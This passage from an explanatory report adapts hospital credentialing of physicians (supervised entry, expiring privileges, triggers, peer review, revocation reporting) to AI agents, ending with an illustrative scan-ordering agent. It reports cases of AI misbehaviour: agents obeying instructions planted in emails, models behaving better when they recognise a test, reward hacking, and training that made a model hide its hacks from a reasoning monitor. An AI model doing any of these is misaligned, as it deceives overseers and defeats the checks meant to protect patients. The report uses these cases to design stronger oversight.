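| Bressman and colleagues' license | A base model for certain functions, with local privileges | Licensing body and accredited health centers | Exams, supervised pilot, clinical results | Retest every year | Complaints or poor local results |
| Bergman's license | An AI for defined work in one setting | Federal office and supervising clinicians | Exams, supervised cases | One or two years | Problems found by monitoring |
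| FDA change control plan | Specified future changes to a device | Manufacturer | Tests described in the plan | None | A significant change outside the plan |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | A hospital's use of an AI tool | Hospital | Local tests and monitoring | None | Each hospital decides |
| Autonomy certificate | A maximum level of autonomy for one configuration | Independent body | Autonomy case and private tests | None | A change to the agent or its environment |
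| AIUC-1 | A company's AI agent | Auditors and outside testers | Code, configuration, logs, adversarial prompts | One year | Possibly a poor quarterly test |

Change control plans and AIUC-1 are in use, and hospitals can follow the Joint Commission guidance voluntarily. The licenses and autonomy certificates have only been proposed, although Utah's pilots resemble the supervised stage of a license. There seem to be no published results showing that any scheme in the table reduces errors or harm. Much of the information about AIUC-1 comes from companies that sell audits or agents, or from people involved in the standard.

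Scheduled retesting can easily miss faults as brief as those at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a five-week fault begins at a random time, a one-day annual test has about a 10% chance of falling within it, and a one-day quarterly test has about a 38% chance. A test that does fall within those five weeks must still be able to detect the fault.

Requiring a review after every change could catch such faults sooner, but only if someone recognizes that a relevant change has happened. Anthropic knew it had changed Claude Code's software, but its reviews and tests missed the bug that deleted the agent's earlier reasoning.

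## Which parts of physician review would work for AI agents?

Some parts of physician review would work for AI agents almost unchanged, but others depend on facts about people that don't hold for software. A hospital can copy an agent, restore it to last month's version, or have it redo last year's work to see whether it would now choose differently, all of which is impossible with a surgeon.

The table lists eight features of the hospital system, with a judgment on whether each would work for AI agents. No one seems to have tested the whole set on agents, so the judgments are based on how each feature has worked for physicians and how agents have failed so far.

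| Feature | Does it transfer? | Main reason or change |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific permission | Yes | Software can enforce the limits |
| Supervised entry | With changes | The agent must repeat it after a major update |
| Triggers | With changes | Many can be automatic, but each needs a fallback |
| Minimum recent use | No | Agents don't get rusty, though evidence about them goes stale |
| Expiry unless renewed | Yes | It catches changes that nobody noticed |
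| Review by equals | No | An agent's nearest equal may share its faults |
| Shared reporting of revocations | With changes | Reports must identify the configuration and arrive quickly |
| Appeal | Mostly no | An agent has no career to protect, but people who depend on it need a way to correct mistakes |

### Permission, entry and triggers

Task-specific permission probably works better for agents than for surgeons. A hospital that withholds a surgical privilege relies on the surgeon, the schedulers and the nurses to respect its decision, but it can deny an agent the tool needed for the task. If the payment system rejects anything over $5,000, an invoice agent can't pay $6,000, whatever its instructions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording such limits in a tool-permission matrix. In its example, an agent that writes clinical notes can read patient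 data but write only drafts, and a physician must approve each note. The paper acknowledges that its framework is untested.

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. Agents sometimes treat text they read as an instruction, so a stranger could email an invoice agent and tell it to pay a new account. Syed and colleagues cite a test in which planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4. That model is old, but most agents still have to read text from outsiders. A company should therefore require approval for the combination of reading email and sending money, as well as for each tool.

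Supervised entry also works for AI agents, as Utah's staged review shows. Unlike a surgeon, an agent can start with a shadow period, in which it makes decisions that nobody carries out while physicians decide the same cases without seeing its answers. This avoids a weakness of the Utah figures, which came from physicians who approved or questioned decisions the AI had already made.

The supervised cases have to cover each kind of work, because an agent may handle the common kind perfectly and a rare kind badly. A surgeon who is careful with gallbladders is probably careful with hernias too, but that assumption is less safe for an agent.

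Triggers for review need to reflect how serious an error is. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that gave the same score of zero to an agent that declined to answer and one that leaked a user's credit card number. A hospital would ignore the first and investigate the second immediately. An agent also leaves a record of everything it does, so software can watch for changes that a department chair would never see, such as the agent suddenly passing half as many cases to a human.

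### Recent use and expiry

A hospital's minimum number of cases helps maintain physicians' skills and ensures that the evidence about them is recent. Only the second purpose applies to AI agents, because a model doesn't lose skill when it isn't used. If an invoice agent last handled a foreign invoice a year ago, tax rules and supplier records may have changed since. The company could require 50 recently checked foreign invoices, and run archived ones through the agent if there aren't enough new ones.

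Expiring permission transfers well to AI agents because an agent loses its permission if the committee forgets to review it. Syed and colleagues recommend re-evaluating agents both on a schedule and after changes to the model, tools, policies or surroundings. The schedule is useful because a company may miss some changes, such as a model update the supplier didn't announce or a change in its patients.

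With a fixed review date, someone also has to compare the agent's current work with its work when it was first approved, which few evaluations do. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an analysis in which 83% of agent evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% covered behavior over time. No good evidence supports any particular interval. A year seems reasonable if major updates and serious errors prompt earlier reviews, but far too long otherwise.

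### When does a new version count as a new practitioner?

An agent can keep the same name after an update that changes its behavior, so the hospital mainly needs to know whether the agent's past record still predicts what it will do. If the record doesn't, the hospital should treat the new configuration as a new practitioner, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

The best way to find out whether a new version decides differently is to replay old cases through both versions, as with the 1,000 past invoices. The hospital must first restore each patient's record to how it stood on the day of the decision. If the two versions make the same decision in 500 out of 500 cases, then by the rule of three the new version would probably change fewer than about 0.6% of decisions on similar cases.

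Replay has some blind spots:

- The record may contain a later note that gives away the answer.
- The new version may ask a question that nobody asked the patient at the time.
- If it orders a scan that the old version didn't, nobody knows what that scan would have shown.
- Last year's cases can't include this year's new disease or drug.

Passing a replay therefore shows that a new version resembles the old one, but not that the new version is safe. If the old version regularly missed a certain kind of tumor, a new version that misses the same tumors will pass.

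Small updates can also add up, so the hospital should count the changes since the last full review and require another full review when the total passes a limit.

Copies of an agent can also diverge as each adds its own notes to memory, so two that are identical in January may decide the same case differently by June. The hospital could treat them as one practitioner only while those notes have little effect on their decisions, which it can check by giving both the same cases.

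### Many copies with the same faults

Copies that really are identical can pool their results, which eases the shortage of cases that makes surgeons so hard to judge. But 1,000 pooled cases may hold less information than they seem to. The statistics for surgeons assumed that errors were independent, but an agent that misreads one hospital's report template will probably misread it every time. Statisticians adjust for this with the effective sample size:

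effective cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each group of similar cases, and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within a group, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 1,000 cases in 20 groups of 50 and ρ = 0.2, the effective number of cases is 1,000 ÷ 10.8, or about 93. If the agent made no errors, the upper limit on its true error rate would be about 3%, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent cases would give. It is therefore better to check a few cases from each of many hospitals, report formats and patient groups than to check many cases of one kind.

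Shared faults also cause agents to fail at the same time. If each of 100 surgeons has an independent 1% chance of becoming dangerous in a given month, a hospital system should expect about one dangerous surgeon a month. If 100 copies of an agent share a single 1% chance, all 100 become dangerous together about once every 100 months, and none do in the other months. The average is the same, but a hospital can cover for one missing surgeon much more easily than for 100 missing agents.

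Suspending an agent may halt a whole service. This gives managers a reason to ignore a trigger, much as a surgeon's revenue does. To reduce the temptation, they can decide in advance on steps short of a full stop:

- requiring a physician to approve each action
- withdrawing permission for only the affected kind of case
- restoring the previous version, if the supplier still offers it

A hospital can also update a few copies of the agent first, so that a fault affects fewer patients. The hospital still needs staff who can do the work without the agent, and they may lose that skill if they never practice.

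### Agents that recognize a test

Scheduled examinations have an extra weakness for AI agents because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently, as a surgeon may take more care when a proctor is in the room.

Research published in 2025 found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use well above chance, and they may be getting better at it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterward, the older version identified tests 12.5% of the time and the newer one 45.5%. But the newer version mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one. An examiner who searched only the models' reasoning for such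 remarks would have concluded that the newer version recognized tests less often.

AI models can behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the task began with a line stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, however, cite a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on its answers.

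Examiners can't yet reliably detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed between tests and real conversations. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed it was being tested.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues then tried to detect individual cases in which a model recognized a test. They trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. None of the methods they tried could reliably predict the symbol from the model's internal activity.

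Their model added the symbol to 91% of answers on a well-known multiple-choice exam, but to only 8% of answers to real users and 1% of answers on a set of realistic agent tasks. This suggests that realistic cases raise less suspicion than exam questions, though the result comes from only one specially trained model.

A scheduled examination shows what an agent can do, but not necessarily what it does in ordinary use. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because an agent that fails a test it has recognized is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

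The best way to keep an agent from recognizing a test is to review its real cases after the fact, as hospitals already do for physicians. The hospital would pick cases at random once the agent has finished them, so there would be no separate test. It would then use examinations mainly to check how the agent handles rare emergencies and to compare versions of the agent.

### A better score without better behavior

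Even when an agent hasn't recognized a test, its score can improve while its behavior doesn't. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any released model, that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. The report tracked reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

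| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in its solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks it didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Training pressure on the reasoning therefore seems to have stopped the model from mentioning its hacks without stopping it from hacking.

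A reviewer who tracked only the first measure would have renewed the agent's permission with growing confidence. Hospitals run a similar risk if they penalize surgeons for recording complications, because surgeons may record fewer of them without patients doing any better. An agent's own account of its work is useful evidence, but a reviewer should compare it with the work itself. The reviewer should also keep at least one measure out of the supplier's training process, so that training can't directly improve the score.

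### Who should do the reviewing?

A physician's reviewer is ideally a colleague with similar qualifications and no stake in the outcome. An agent's closest equal is another AI system, which may run on the same model and miss the same errors. A physician understands the patient but works and fails differently from an agent. No reviewer is both fully expert and fully independent, so a hospital will need several.

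| Reviewer | Accuracy | Independence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's physicians | Know the patients, but disagree with each other and tire | Moderate, since the agent may be reducing their workload | Random samples and disputed cases |
| The supplier | Knows what has changed, but has missed faults in its own products | Low | Notice of changes and early warnings |
| Outside testers | Good at finding general weaknesses, but don't know the hospital | High, if the supplier doesn't choose or pay them | First approval and major updates |
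| Another AI | Can read every case, but may miss new kinds of error | Low if it uses the same model | Screening |

Physicians' time is the main constraint on review. At five minutes a case, 400 cases take 33 hours. Physicians also tend to accept an AI's recommendation even when it is wrong, so they should decide what they would have done before they see the agent's answer. They often disagree about hard cases, as the radiologists did, so they need a detailed form, some training and a second opinion on anything that could end a permission.

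The supplier has the most information about the agent, but also the strongest reason to interpret it in the agent's favor. It can also be slow to notice its own faults, as Anthropic was. Outside testers are more independent, and a hospital can refuse to buy an agent unless the contract allows outside testing.

AI reviewers are cheap enough to examine everything, and they don't have to be more capable than the agent. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, found that a weaker model could effectively monitor a stronger one for reward hacking by reading its reasoning. Google's result shows how this could fail if training teaches the stronger model to leave the hacks out of its reasoning.

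The AI reviewer also needs the original records. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues describe research in which agents that rarely invented facts when working alone did so at rates approaching 14% when they worked in a chain, because later agents had to build on earlier errors. A reviewer that reads only the first agent's summary could have the same problem.

### Who is responsible for the agent's mistakes?

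Physicians may not want to review agents if it makes them liable. In interviews with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues found that health care agents still worked under near-total human oversight. They also describe a "double bind" in US malpractice law: a physician can be blamed for following an AI's harmful advice or for ignoring its helpful advice.

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. Each read four scenarios in which an AI had prescribed a drug and the patient had a serious reaction. In all four, the clinicians held organizations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible than the patient's clinician or the patient. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and passed the case to a clinician who agreed with it. Clinicians seem more willing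 to accept blame for a decision they had a real chance to make.

About two-thirds of respondents would not permit AI prescribing unless the AI passed uncertain cases to a clinician. On average, respondents rated an AI with unreliable confidence scores as less safe than one that never passed cases on. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the confidence level at which a case goes to a clinician.

Even with these safeguards in mind, few respondents supported letting an AI prescribe without a clinician's approval. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and was 5% or less for new prescriptions. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues think the results probably lean negative. Still, one clinician's comment that AI is "just another source of liability" raises a practical concern, because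 a physician who fears being blamed for every sampled case might decline to review or might flag everything.

A hospital could reduce this fear by stating in writing that retrospective reviewers judge the agent's performance and don't adopt its decisions as their own. Courts might not always respect that distinction, so the hospital should also insure its reviewers. Unlike retrospective reviewers, physicians who approve an action in advance can stop it. They need enough time to do so, because a rushed approval protects the supplier more than the patient.

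### Reporting revocations and hearing appeals

A shared record of revoked permissions could protect more people if it covered agents than it does for physicians. Duntsch operated at one hospital at a time, but hundreds of hospitals may use the same agent on the same day. If one discovers a dangerous fault, the others need to know within hours. Nobody appears to run a database like the National Practitioner Data Bank for agents.

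A useful report would identify the model version, instructions, tools, task and type of error, because another hospital can't tell from "the scan-ordering agent failed" whether it has the same agent. Feng and colleagues propose storing autonomy certificates with an agent's metadata, where other developers and agents can read them. Hospitals could share revocation notices the same way. A hospital that receives a notice should check its own agent but not automatically suspend it, since the first hospital's instructions may have caused the fault.

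The reporting rule shouldn't copy the data bank's 30-day threshold. Several of the faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted less than 30 days, so hospitals could have restricted the agents, waited for a fix and reported nothing. Hospitals may be more willing to report software than to report colleagues, but suppliers could still discourage reports through confidentiality clauses.

Physicians get hearings because losing a privilege can end a career, and because rivals sometimes act in bad faith. An agent has no career, so a hospital can suspend it first and investigate afterward. The supplier may lose money, but its contract can address that loss.

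A mistaken suspension can still hurt patients who are waiting for care. The manager of the affected service should be able to ask someone who wasn't involved to recheck the errors within a day or two, while the suspension stays in force. Patients also need a way to have a person reconsider a decision about them, whether or not the agent keeps its permission.

### An illustration: an agent that orders follow-up scans

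The following design is an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and no hospital has tested it.

Radiologists often recommend a follow-up scan, such as another chest CT in six months for a small spot on the lung, and busy clinics sometimes forget to order it. Suppose a hospital wants an agent to handle 2,000 of these recommendations a month. The hospital defines a serious error as one that could delay a diagnosis or injure the patient. An audit found that hospital staff make serious errors in 1% of cases, so the hospital will accept the same rate from the agent.

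| The agent may do alone | It must ask a physician | It may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Order the recommended CT or ultrasound for an adult, if it needs no contrast dye | Order a scan with contrast dye, handle conflicting reports, or decide that a recommended scan is unnecessary | Cancel a clinician's order, order a biopsy, or change its own instructions |

The ordering system enforces these limits and blocks more than 150 orders a day, which is well above the agent's normal load.

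Before it handles live cases, the agent works through 1,000 old ones. It then enters service in two stages:

1. **First 300 decisions.** A physician approves each one in advance. The agent advances if it has made no more than six serious errors.
2. **Next 1,000 decisions.** The agent acts alone, and a physician checks each decision within one working day, usually before the scan takes place. It passes if it has made no more than 17 serious errors.

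An agent with a true error rate of 1% would pass both stages about 95% of the time. An agent with a 2% rate would pass about 18% of the time, and one with a 3% rate almost never. The pass marks allow some errors because requiring perfection would fail most agents that are as good as the staff. At 2,000 decisions a month, the two stages take about three weeks.

After that, physicians check a random sample each month. The sample includes cases where the agent ordered nothing, because a forgotten scan is the error the hospital most wants to prevent. Suppose the serious error rate rises from 1% to 3%:

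| Cases checked each month | Errors that trigger a focused review | False alarms at 1% | Chance of detection at 3% | Physician time at 5 minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.8% | 35% | 8 hours |
| 400 | 9 | 2.1% | 85% | 33 hours |

These percentages come from the same formula used for the surgeon's deaths. With 100 cases and a 3% error rate, for example, the chance of finding three errors or fewer is about 65%, so the chance of finding four or more is about 35%.

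The rise from 1% to 3% means 40 extra serious errors a month. Detecting it would take an average of 2.8 monthly reviews with the smaller sample and 1.2 with the larger one, so about 65 more serious errors would occur before detection with the smaller sample.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognize every error. If they miss one in five, the chance of detection with the larger sample falls from 85% to about 62%.

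The hospital could instead check 100 cases a week and start a focused review whenever it finds four errors. This would give an 82% chance of detection within four weeks, often much sooner, but the chance of a false alarm over those four weeks would rise to 7%. For an agent that a supplier can update overnight, the earlier warning is probably worth the extra false alarms.

An AI reviewer could make better use of physicians' time. Suppose it reads all 2,000 decisions, catches 70% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions. At a 1% error rate, it would flag about 113 cases, and physicians would confirm 14 errors. At 3%, it would flag about 139 and they would confirm 42, a clear increase. But if an update tripled the number of errors by introducing a kind the AI reviewer couldn't recognize, physicians would still confirm only about 14, so the hospital also keeps the random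 sample.

Some events lead to action without waiting for the sample:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An order for the wrong patient, or a missed scan that delayed a cancer diagnosis | The agent stops, and staff take over |
| Too many serious errors in a sample | A physician approves every order until a focused review is complete |
| A sudden change in how often the agent orders scans or passes cases to physicians | Staff check 50 recent cases the same day |
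| A revocation notice from another hospital with the same configuration | Staff replay the reported cases |

The agent's permission to act alone expires after 12 months. A committee that includes a radiologist, a quality manager and someone from outside the hospital compares the agent's recent work with that of its first approved version. If the committee doesn't vote to renew, the agent can still prepare orders, but a physician has to approve each one.

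Changes to the agent have their own rules:

| Change | What the hospital requires |
|---|---|
| A small correction to the instructions | Replay of 500 cases, with a physician checking every changed decision |
| A new guideline | Replay of 1,000 cases, plus new cases that test the guideline |
| A new or retuned model | Outside testing, replay, and both entry stages again |
| Permission to order scans with contrast dye | Both entry stages for those scans only |
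| A suspected unannounced update | Physician approval of every order until the supplier explains the change |

To catch unannounced updates, the hospital runs the same 200 old cases every night and looks for more changed decisions than usual.

Physicians would spend about 475 hours on review in the first year with the larger monthly sample, not counting the replays and follow-up of alarms. Each replacement of the model would add about 108 hours. Handling all 24,000 recommendations themselves, at five minutes each, would take 2,000 hours, so the agent would still save them most of that time.

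A small hospital with 200 recommendations a month would save much less. It couldn't check 400 cases a month even if it reviewed every recommendation, and the entry stages would take more than six months. Ten such hospitals with the same configuration could each check 40 cases a month and combine the results. Together they would have the same 85% chance of detecting a shared fault as the 400-case sample, and each would spend about three hours on review. But a fault that came from one hospital's own records would appear only in that hospital's 40 cases, where it would be easy to mistake for bad luck.
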